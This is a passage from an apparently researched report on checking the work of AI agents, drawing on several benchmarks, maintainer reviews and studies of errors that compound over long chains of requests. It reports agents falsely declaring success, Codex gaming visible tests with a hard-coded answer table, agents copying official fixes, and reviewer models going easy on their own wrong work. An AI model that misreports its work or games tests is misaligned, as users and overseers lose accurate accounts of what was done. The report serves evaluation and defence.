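False success was rare in telecom, perhaps because the simulated customer can check the agent's claims. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent has access to the system. In telecom, according to the paper that introduced the benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer has a simulated phone and tools for operating it, such as a switch for airplane mode. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data works again, the customer can look at the status bar and reply that it doesn't, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself before the conversation ends.

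The evidence for this explanation is thin. The search found 15 false successes among 442 telecom failures, which shows that the rate was low but not why. It may have missed some, since several of the search phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders. Missed cases can't account for the whole difference, because even if all the ambiguous telecom failures were false successes, the share would be 21%, less than half that of the airline tasks. But telecom is the only one of the three domains that gives the customer tools, and repairing a phone differs from changing a booking in many other ways. Advani therefore calls the explanation a hypothesis. A direct test would run the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's tools.

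A team can copy this arrangement with little effort where the system's state is easy to read. When the agent claims completion, a read-only script looks up the relevant row, sends the result to the agent and records it. Even if this doesn't discourage false claims, it detects them.

### Ten self-declared fixes

Lei and Lei applied this kind of check to announcements on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents. They collected 179 announcements made between 31 August and 12 October 2026 and found 18 distinct fixes that the announcing account had declared successful. Ten were changes to named files. The other eight concerned the system's behaviour, which can't be confirmed by reading the source code. Lei and Lei set these eight aside, so the appropriate verdict for them is "not checked".

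For each of the ten claims, Lei and Lei searched the named file for the safeguard that the announcement described. Four claims (40%) failed this check, but the study doesn't establish that any of the four fixes was missing. Two of the safeguards were in a different file from the one announced. A third was in a file with the right name, in a folder that the search did not cover. The fourth was within the area searched, and Lei and Lei concede that they can't reproduce their verdict on it. Announcing the wrong file is still a fault, since it misdirects anyone who looks for the fix, but it is a different fault from claiming a repair that never happened.

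Another of their tests is unsound. It required the file's last modification to come at or after the announcement, so an agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair will fail unless someone edits the file again.

Ten claims can show very little about agents in general, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12 to 74%. Lei and Lei point out that the ten are all the code-level claims in their collection, so 40% is the exact rate for that platform and period, but it can't predict the rate elsewhere. They also did the checking themselves, and one of them operates the account that made the announcements, so it is unclear how far the claims were an agent's own. The case is more useful for showing that a checker should record exactly what it searched for and where, because otherwise nobody can tell a false claim from a faulty search.

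Lei and Lei also ran none of the code, so even the six passes show only that a safeguard is present.

### A worked example: DeployBench's verifier

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 51 tasks based on published research software. In each task, the agent receives a paper, its code and a bare Linux machine, and must install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. When the agent stops, a hidden verifier runs a shortened version of that experiment on the machine.

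One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to new work by training only a small number of added parameters. The verifier runs the project's training script on 64 examples for three steps. To pass, the run must finish on the GPU without crashing and produce new, non-empty output files, including one that the script writes only when it reaches the part of the method that distributes the parameters. Old files left on the machine don't count, and neither do successful tests of other parts of the software.

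GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tested it on a toy model and reported "SUCCESS" when the test passed. The hidden run then crashed because a package that the training script needs was missing, and the agent failed the task. Its test did not cover the part of the software that the experiment depends on.

The verifier works in two layers. The first searches the log for general problems such as crashes, failed compilation and missing packages, and the second looks for the outputs of the particular experiment. Of 255 runs, 181 failed. The first layer caught 82 of these. The other 99 appeared to work and failed only the second layer, so the first layer alone would have wrongly passed them. To guard against false rejections, Wang and colleagues wrote a reference installation for each of the 51 tasks and confirmed that they all pass. They also used a language model to diagnose failed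 runs, but did not let it change a verdict.

Agents ended 161 of the runs themselves. Of these, 102 failed, and the agent had reported success in 60 of the failures. At most 58 of the runs that passed ended with a report of success, so such reports were false at least half the time. A report of partial success was a far more reliable warning, since 32 of the 33 runs that ended with one failed. The strongest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also gave false reports of success. It ended 31 runs itself, 12 of which failed, and it had reported success in all 12.

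The agents were told to run a "simple smoke test", a quick check that the software starts, and not to run the full experiments, so an agent that ran only a weak check was partly following instructions. But the agents were also told that experiments would follow, so "SUCCESS" was still a false statement about whether the machine was ready. A team can avoid this ambiguity by specifying in its request which run will count as completion.

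This kind of verifier takes a lot of work to write. Wang and colleagues wrote each one by hand, along with its reference installation, and they say this work is why they have only 51 tasks.

### An evaluator that operates the application

A new application has no published experiment to repeat, but an agent can check its state by using it. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, the March 2026 account mentioned earlier, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic compares a single agent with a team of three. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a web browser as a user would, whereas some reviewing agents only read the finished code. It also tests the application's database and the addresses where it receives requests.

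Rajasekaran gave a single agent and a three-agent system, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program for making 2D video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls because the code connecting them to the game was broken. In the three agents' program, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the physics was rough and a large wall blocked the way through the level.

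By using the program, the evaluator found faults that would not be visible in a screenshot of the opening page. A tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the start and end of the mouse drag. A request to change the order of animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a number.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. Rajasekaran ran each system once and judged the results personally. The planner also turned the request into a 16-feature specification, well beyond what the single agent attempted, and the three agents had 18 times as long to work.

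In a second project, using the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the three agents built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The evaluator's three rounds took 25 minutes and cost $10.39, or 8% of the total cost. The two rounds of building that followed its reports cost $42.77. Among other faults, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

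With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on work the generator could do reliably alone, but still helped with harder parts. In the first project, the evaluator had missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tried thoroughly, even after several rounds of adjustment. In the second project, it could not hear the music. A team that uses such an evaluator should have it list the features it operated and mark everything else "not checked".

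## How far passing tests can be trusted

Most automated validation still relies on test suites. A suite tries particular inputs, but a requirement applies to every input the software may receive. For example, the $500 approval rule covers both a refund of $500.01 and one of $90,000, but a suite will try only a few such amounts. A pass is therefore direct evidence only of how the software behaves on the inputs tested.

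How much passing tests show about untested requests depends on how the team chose the tests. Suppose it drew them at random from the requests that users will send. A program that mishandles a share f of those requests would pass n tests with probability (1 − f)^n. With f = 5% and n = 59 (illustrative figures), that probability is just under 5%, so 59 passes would be good evidence that the program handles at least 95% of requests correctly. They would still be poor evidence about rare requests. If one request in 1,000 is a large refund without approval, 59 random tests have only about a 6% chance of including one.

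People and agents test the cases that occur to them, so real test suites are not random samples. This helps when they think of a rare case that random sampling would probably miss, but the cases they overlook go untested. There is no formula for how far passing such a suite can be trusted, so researchers compare its results with a stronger oracle, such as tests the generator never saw or the judgement of the software's maintainers.

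Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a common measure of a suite's thoroughness, but even full coverage doesn't guarantee that passing tests can be trusted. If refund code lacks a needed approval check, tests of two ordinary refunds can run every line without revealing the omission. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage tracked bug detection closely when models wrote their tests from correct code. Teams most need that link when the code has bugs, but it did not carry over to tests written from buggy code.

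### Why the generator's own tests are weak evidence

A test written from buggy code can require the buggy behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. An "equals" method should return "true" for two pieces of text that contain the same characters, even if they are stored in different kinds of object. The buggy version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored differently. A model that saw this version wrote a test that required "false". That test passes on the buggy code and would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

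The study covered 11 models and 318 methods with real bugs. Models given the buggy version of a method wrote more tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct, and fewer that exposed the bug, than models given the repaired version.

Many tests written by agents barely check the result. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak signs of a check on the result, or none. Banik classified the changes by their syntax, so the figure may include changes to the set-up of tests that already checked the result. Better instructions only partly solve this problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied inputs that trigger a fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, but the resulting suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written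 code.

Even good tests have a second weakness if the generator can run them. An agent that keeps editing until the visible tests pass will finish with a pass whether or not the code is right. *Hidden tests*, which the generator cannot see or change, don't have this problem.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent received a written specification and a visible test suite in which each test exercises one feature. A hidden suite tests the same features in combination and requires nothing beyond the specification. The visible suites average 59 tests and the hidden suites 93. The gap is the visible pass rate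 minus the hidden pass rate, so it is zero for a program that fully meets the specification.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings but scored much lower on the hidden tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which attempts to develop further.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, which translates C programs into machine code. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run selected the lookup table because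 it had the higher visible score. A team that picks the best of several attempts by their visible test scores can make the same mistake without knowing it had a better candidate.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agent built features that worked separately but not together. In a database task, one agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. It passed every visible test but only about 35% of the hidden ones, a rough figure because there were only 11. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the result failed because the grouping code could not find the columns from the join. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which normally means raising a score without doing what the user wants. They accept that the database failure was not deliberate.

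Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it on the compiler task by 25 points.

A large test suite can still omit a whole kind of behaviour. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, and it passes a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that valid programs produce correct output.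 The refund tests had the same omission.

### Security patches that stop the crash

Security patches often come with a very narrow test. The report of a flaw usually includes an input that crashes the program, and the obvious check is to run that input again. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this check with a stricter one in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, using 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects. They rebuilt each patched program, ran the crashing input ten times, and then ran the project's existing tests. Last, they ran tests the patching agent had not seen, which the project's maintainers had added with their own fix.

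| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the 112 patches from Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, 101 stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' tests. If the maintainers' tests are taken as the standard for correctness, 44 of the 112 patches were defective and the crash check passed 33 of them, a false-pass rate of 75%. The existing tests had an even higher false-pass rate. Only six patches failed them, so they passed at least 38 of the 44 defective ones.

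In the PHP programming language, for example, the function range() returns a list of values between two endpoints. The faulty version added up internal codes for the endpoints' types to decide whether to treat both as text. Some combinations of a number and something else reached the total meant for two text endpoints, so the function tried to read a number as text. According to Le and colleagues, the call range(9.9, []), with an empty list as the second endpoint, crashed the program.

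PHP's maintainers fixed the crash in range() by replacing the sum with a direct check of the endpoints' types, so that mixed endpoints go to the code for numbers. A more defensive fix keeps the sum but raises an error just before the function reads the text if either endpoint isn't text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately allows calls such as range(9.9, '0'), where it converts the text '0' to a number and counts down from 9.9. The maintainers' fix passes their new test, which checks for that exact list, but the defensive fix fails because it rejects the call.

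The defensive fix in this example prevents the unsafe read but breaks a legitimate use of the function. Le and colleagues argue that a fix that silences the crash but damages the feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it hides the flaw, which goes too far in this case. A patch that fails the maintainers' tests may still have closed the security hole, so the 33 failures do not necessarily mean that 33 programs remain open to attack. The paper concedes that the maintainers' tests can also be too narrow or incomplete, and each figure comes from a single run.

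The study also shows that when an agent can see the test that will score it, it can improve mostly on that test. For the 62 bugs in projects written in Go, the crashing input was a short, readable program. When Sonnet 4.0 received it, the number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* therefore suggests asking the vendor of a patching tool whether its score includes maintainers' tests or only the crash check.

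### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers can also judge a change directly. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published a study based on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects and scores each proposed change with automated tests. METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 changes by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

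Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the share of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score.

Both results include an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so a refusal does not always mean that a change is bad. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of problems, its adjusted score is 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points.

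Together, the two gaps imply that the agents' changes passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged changes for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers refused roughly three in five of the changes that had passed, or two in five after adjusting for their strictness. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes, which leaves a margin of about 13 points on either side of 68% that METR's error bars don't include. Within that margin, the average gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, so there is a gap but its size is uncertain.

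The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change: it did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are false passes, meaning that the code passed the tests but doesn't work. Poor style makes later work harder, but test suites don't check for it. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. The refusals therefore don't show that half of all passing changes are broken.

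METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. METR also suggests that better prompting might remove many of the objections. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, but the maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, which made the conditions harsher than normal.

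Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in the subject, provides some evidence on newer models. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark in which more than 20 open-source maintainers define what they would merge, and reports that the most capable models still struggle. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark scores each change against a weighted list of criteria, and that failing any essential criterion reduces the score to zero. This standard is demanding, and the results aren't comparable with METR's.

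### Tests that reject correct work

Test suites can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the problems.

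In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a tool for diagramming Python code show the types of values. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the first test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the description. One of these problems came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three faults. The tests cover all three, although the description mentions only one.

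The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI deliberately selected. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's check found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The two results can both be true, because a change that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. False rejections also can't explain why maintainers refused so many changes that had *passed*.

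OpenAI had recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review confirmed by researchers identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers identified 34.1%. Some broken tasks could reject a correct fix, and others could accept an incomplete one. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, more than twice the share that the automated review found. By then the best models scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed some of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

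Correct work can also fail because of how the tests are set up and run. In one trace from Le and colleagues, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in a web framework and then updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers' new tests changed the same lines of the same file, so the evaluation program could not insert them and recorded a failure. In one full run, conflicts of this kind affected about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues solved the problem by restoring the affected test files to their original state before inserting the new tests. They also recommend recording a test that could not run as an evaluation error, not as a failed test.

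### Criteria first, and tests out of the generator's reach

Republic World advises teams to write acceptance criteria before the agent writes any code. Nobody can then copy the expected results from faulty code. For the refund feature, the criteria would state the approval limit, who may approve refunds, and what should happen to a refund above or below the limit.

If the code already exists, hiding it from the model that writes the tests is a partial remedy. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had a model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. These tests exposed more bugs and were less likely to treat buggy behaviour as correct. Showing the model the code alongside the description helped little. But the description was itself derived from the buggy code, so it recovered the intended behaviour only some of the time. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness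 for LLM Code* (2026) likewise concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a person.

For critical workflows, Republic World also recommends a separate set of tests that the agent cannot change without human approval. Blocking edits isn't enough if the agent can read the tests or find the answer elsewhere. In the cases Le and colleagues describe, one agent found the official fix by searching the web, another found a matching earlier fix in the project's history, and a third read it from a folder meant for the evaluation program. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories. A company's new feature has no published fix to find, but its hidden tests should still be stored where only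 the validator can read them. When a hidden test fails, the team should report which requirement the code broke without revealing the test itself.

### Breaking the code on purpose

A test should also be capable of failing. The simplest way to check this is to run a new test on the code from before the change. If it passes there, it provides no evidence that the change did anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applied this check to performance fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) inspected 212 code changes by hand, and its list of ways model-written code can be wrong after validation includes patches where the model had changed nothing.

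*Mutation testing* extends the idea to code that already works. A tool, or a person, makes one small change to the code, producing a *mutant*, and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. If every test passes, the suite would not notice that defect. Here is a function that decides whether the shop may pay a refund:

```python
def may_pay(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 500 or approved
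```

Suppose the suite tries refunds of $50 and $200 without approval and checks that the shop pays both. Both tests pass, and together they run every line. The table lists five mutants, each with a test that catches it.

| Mutant (illustrative) | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | $50 without approval: pay |
| The function always answers "pay" | $600 without approval: refuse |
| "<=" becomes "<" | Exactly $500 without approval: pay |
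| "or approved" disappears | $600 with approval: pay |
| 500 becomes 550 | $500.01 without approval: refuse |

The original suite catches only the first mutant. The second effectively removes the approval check, the experiment Republic World suggests for this feature. A $600 test catches the second mutant but misses the one with a limit of $550, which only a test just above the original limit catches. The five tests in the table catch all five mutants.

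Not every surviving mutant points to a missing test. If refunds are always in whole dollars, changing "<= 500" to "< 501" never changes a result, so no test can catch it. Someone has to examine the survivors, and a large program can produce thousands of mutants, so it is reasonable to start with the critical components.

Mutation testing also measures the suite against the code rather than the requirement. If the agent had misread the limit as $5,000 and tested for that, its suite could catch every mutant and still pass code that enforces the wrong limit. In the original refund case, the code had no approval check for a mutation tool to remove.

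## What happens when an unnoticed error is built on

Suppose the shop accepts the faulty refund code. It then asks for a button that refunds every ticket to a cancelled event, and the agent makes the button call the existing refund function. Next, the shop asks for a monthly report of refunds by approving manager. The agent finds large refunds with no manager attached, assumes they are normal and labels them "automatic". Correcting the original mistake now means changing three features, and the report makes the missing approvals look intended.

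Most benchmarks can't show how an unnoticed error affects later work, because they give an agent one request on code that people wrote and check the result once. Some use longer sequences of requests but stop at the first error. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts how many change requests in a row an agent can handle before it fails. To measure the effect on later work, and so learn how soon someone needs to find the error, an experiment has to continue past it.

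### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran such an experiment at Amazon. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, uses the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, cut into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers made along with new tests. The agent receives a written specification of the change but never sees those tests.

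The agent edits the code, runs whatever checks it chooses and submits when it judges the request complete. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent does not see the results. The next request starts a new conversation with the code as the agent left it, whether or not that code works. A submission that fails its own hidden tests is a *silent miss*. A test that passed before a submission and fails after it is a *regression*.

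Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted every chain eight times. Most of the projects are small, and half the chains start from about 1,200 lines of code or fewer.

### From 95% of requests to 39% of chains

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed when given singly | 95% | |
| Requests completed within a chain | 74% | 66–84% |
| Chains whose final code passes every hidden test | 51% | 39–67% |
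| Chains with no miss or regression at any step | 39% | 28–56% |

Most of the drop from 95% to 74% comes from earlier mistakes rather than new ones. A request in a chain counts as completed only if the agent also repairs any earlier requests that are still failing. Agents introduced a new error on 8.6% of requests, and another 18.3% failed only because an earlier error was still there.

The 51% measure is based only on the code after request 20, so it includes chains in which the agent broke something and later repaired it. The 39% measure excludes chains with an error at any point, and simple compounding predicts it well. If each request has a probability h of introducing the first error, the probability of 20 requests without one is (1 − h)^20. With h = 4.5%, that is about 40%. Cuadron and Gupta found rates of roughly 3 to 6% per request, depending on the model, and the formula came within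 3 percentage points of each model's result on its first attempts.

At an error rate of 4.5% per request, a chain of 15 requests has an even chance of containing an error. For 90% of 20-request chains to be free of errors, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, or one error in every 190 requests.

The formula describes an average over very different chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and none completed another 44. If failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one chain of either kind. A team therefore can't take 40% as the odds for its own project.

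Some of the misses are probably faults in the benchmark. Language models wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and three models from different companies had to approve each one, but no person has reviewed them yet. When a model re-examined the doubtful failures, it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failed requests (17%) to tests that required more than the specification or contradicted it. Removing that share of the misses from the calculation above would raise the share of error-free chains from 40% to about 47%.

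### How agents break their own earlier work

Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but the failure rate after a passing run was 8.3%, barely below the overall rate of 8.6%. Like other tests that a generator writes for itself, these mostly checked what the agent had built, which did not always match the specification.

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first error included a regression. Most of these regressions (85%) broke something from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. In 38.5% of first errors, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour failed, so a team that tested only the new feature would miss all of these errors.

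In one case, request 8 asked for three markers in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. A programmer can place these markers above a function. Two of them, "argument" and "option", had to register the function as a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked it to let programmers combine the three markers on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve and found that the latest commit had just added the markers. It concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote two of them so that they did nothing by themselves. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

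In another case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 undid correct work because of outdated tests. The project, lkml, still contained two old tests that expected a colon in its output, although an earlier request had removed the colon. The agent saw the tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. This error is partly a product of the experiment, because the developers had updated those tests and the benchmark hid the new versions. But a real project can also contain outdated tests. (Cuadron and Gupta chose both cases for clarity, so they don't show how common such errors are.)

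A simple precaution is to add the tests for each accepted request to the project, where the agent can run them. In a separate comparison, this raised the success rate on the next request by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Some of that gain may come from the tests revealing names and conventions that later requests rely on.

Without such help, agents rarely recovered. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again, usually within one or two requests. An error that survives the next couple of requests is therefore likely to stay until someone points it out. Agents can also act on outdated assumptions within a single task if they reason for too long without checking their environment, according to research from Amazon's cloud division described by Fortune (2026).

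### Agent-written code or unchecked code?

Later requests might fail because agents write code that is hard to extend, or because nobody has corrected the mistakes in it. Careful checking would do little about the first problem, so Cuadron and Gupta tested the two explanations separately.

To test whether it matters who wrote the existing code, one experiment gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, both of which had passed all the hidden tests so far. The project's developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying until each change passed. Across eleven models, success on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code, and averaged 1 point lower. The comparison excludes between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects for each model, because the agent never produced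 a version that passed. Those are probably the harder projects, where agent-written code might be a worse base.

In one experiment, agents continued working after an unnoticed error, and the next request counted as a failure only if it failed its own tests. Across five models, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often than it did after a request that had passed. Part of that difference arises because hard requests tend to follow one another. Three models were therefore also given the same next requests on the developers' correct code.

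| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after a silent miss | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The increase of 9 to 19 points is much larger than the 1-point effect of authorship, although the interval for Fable 5 includes zero. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways. The runs after a miss continued the old conversation, while the others started a new one. Two of the models also had different reasoning settings in the two sets.

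Requests also fail more often as errors accumulate. In the main experiment, the average failure rate across the ten models was 6.5% when no earlier request was failing, 12% when one was and 26% when three or more were. This doesn't establish that earlier errors cause later ones, because chains with many errors also tend to be more difficult.

Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out a feature before requesting another that depends on it. Their data suggest checking more widely. Even when the next request did not touch the code from an earlier request whose failure went unnoticed, it failed 14 to 26 points more often than it did on the developers' code. The intervals are wide, and the study doesn't explain why an error should affect unrelated work. But a team that checks only the features it expects to build on is assuming that it can tell which code a later request will depend on.

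### Reviewing agents missed most of the errors

A second agent could review the code for each request before work on the next one starts. To test this, the ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations. Each author model contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct one it had written for the same request. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code. They could run it and write their own tests, and nearly always did.

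Cuadron and Gupta score each reviewer with *Youden's J*, the share of wrong work rejected plus the share of correct work accepted, minus 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that accepts everything or decides by coin toss scores 0. In the notation used earlier for the defective share of passed work, J is t − a.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
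| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest J of the ten models. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Their strictness didn't make them better at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, since they rejected correct ones almost as often as wrong ones.

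Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a lenient reviewer passes 85% of the defective changes and 95% of the correct ones. It passes 170 defective changes and 760 correct ones, so 18% of the changes it passes are defective, compared with 20% before review. Of the 70 changes it rejects, 40 are correct. A reviewer with GPT-6 Astra's rates would reject about 586 of the 1,000 changes, and 19.5% of those it passed would still be defective.

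These results are worse than those of Shen and colleagues, where a pass from Opus at high effort roughly halved the odds that a change was defective. With the rates in the table, a pass from Opus 5.5 reduces those odds by only about a sixth. The pairing may explain some of the difference, because each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart from the same model, so a reviewer could not use the general quality of the code as a clue. Unfair hidden tests may also make the reviewers look worse than they are. But even if a sixth of the "wrong" implementations were acceptable and Opus 5.5 had passed all of them, it would still have accepted about 72% of the rest.

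The strict reviewers were more lenient with their own work, accepting 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52% of other models' wrong implementations, even though nobody had told them which were theirs.

The compounding formula gives a rough estimate of how much a reviewer would help over a whole chain. If Opus 5.5 caught 23% of the misses and the agent repaired them all immediately, the error rate would fall from 4.5% to about 3.5% per request, and the share of error-free chains would rise from 40% to 49%. The reviewer would also reject one or two correctly handled requests in each chain. A check that caught 80% of the misses would raise the share of error-free chains to 83%.

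### What one message from outside recovers

An agent might not need a full review to recover. Someone who tries a feature can often tell that it doesn't work, even if they don't know why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it helps to give an agent only that information. Whenever a hidden test failed after one of the first 19 requests, they sent the agent the request again with a message that external verification had failed. The agent then had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

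On average, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For three of the ten models, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains with at least one regression by 3 to 9 points for every model, probably because the agent begins the repair in a new conversation, with no memory of the work it is repairing.

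The message in this experiment came from the hidden tests, so it arrived after every failure they detected. A person who tries each feature for a minute would miss some of those failures. The 8-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of message than to what a team should expect.

Further experiments with five models kept each chain in one continuous conversation. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time, about as often as after a request that had been correct from the start. The rate was 23 to 31% after a failed repair. Mistakes that are easier to repair may also be less harmful, which could explain some of the difference. Telling the model that something was wrong helped, but restarting in a new conversation on the same broken code without that message did not help any of the three models tested.

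More specific information helped more. In the continuous conversations, the bare message led GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 to repair about 30% of their misses in one round. Adding the names of the failing tests raised this to about 46%, and it took three or four rounds of the bare message to do as well. With a new conversation for each repair, naming the tests made an even larger difference:

| Model | Repaired after the bare message | Repaired after four bare messages | Repaired once told the test names |
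|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

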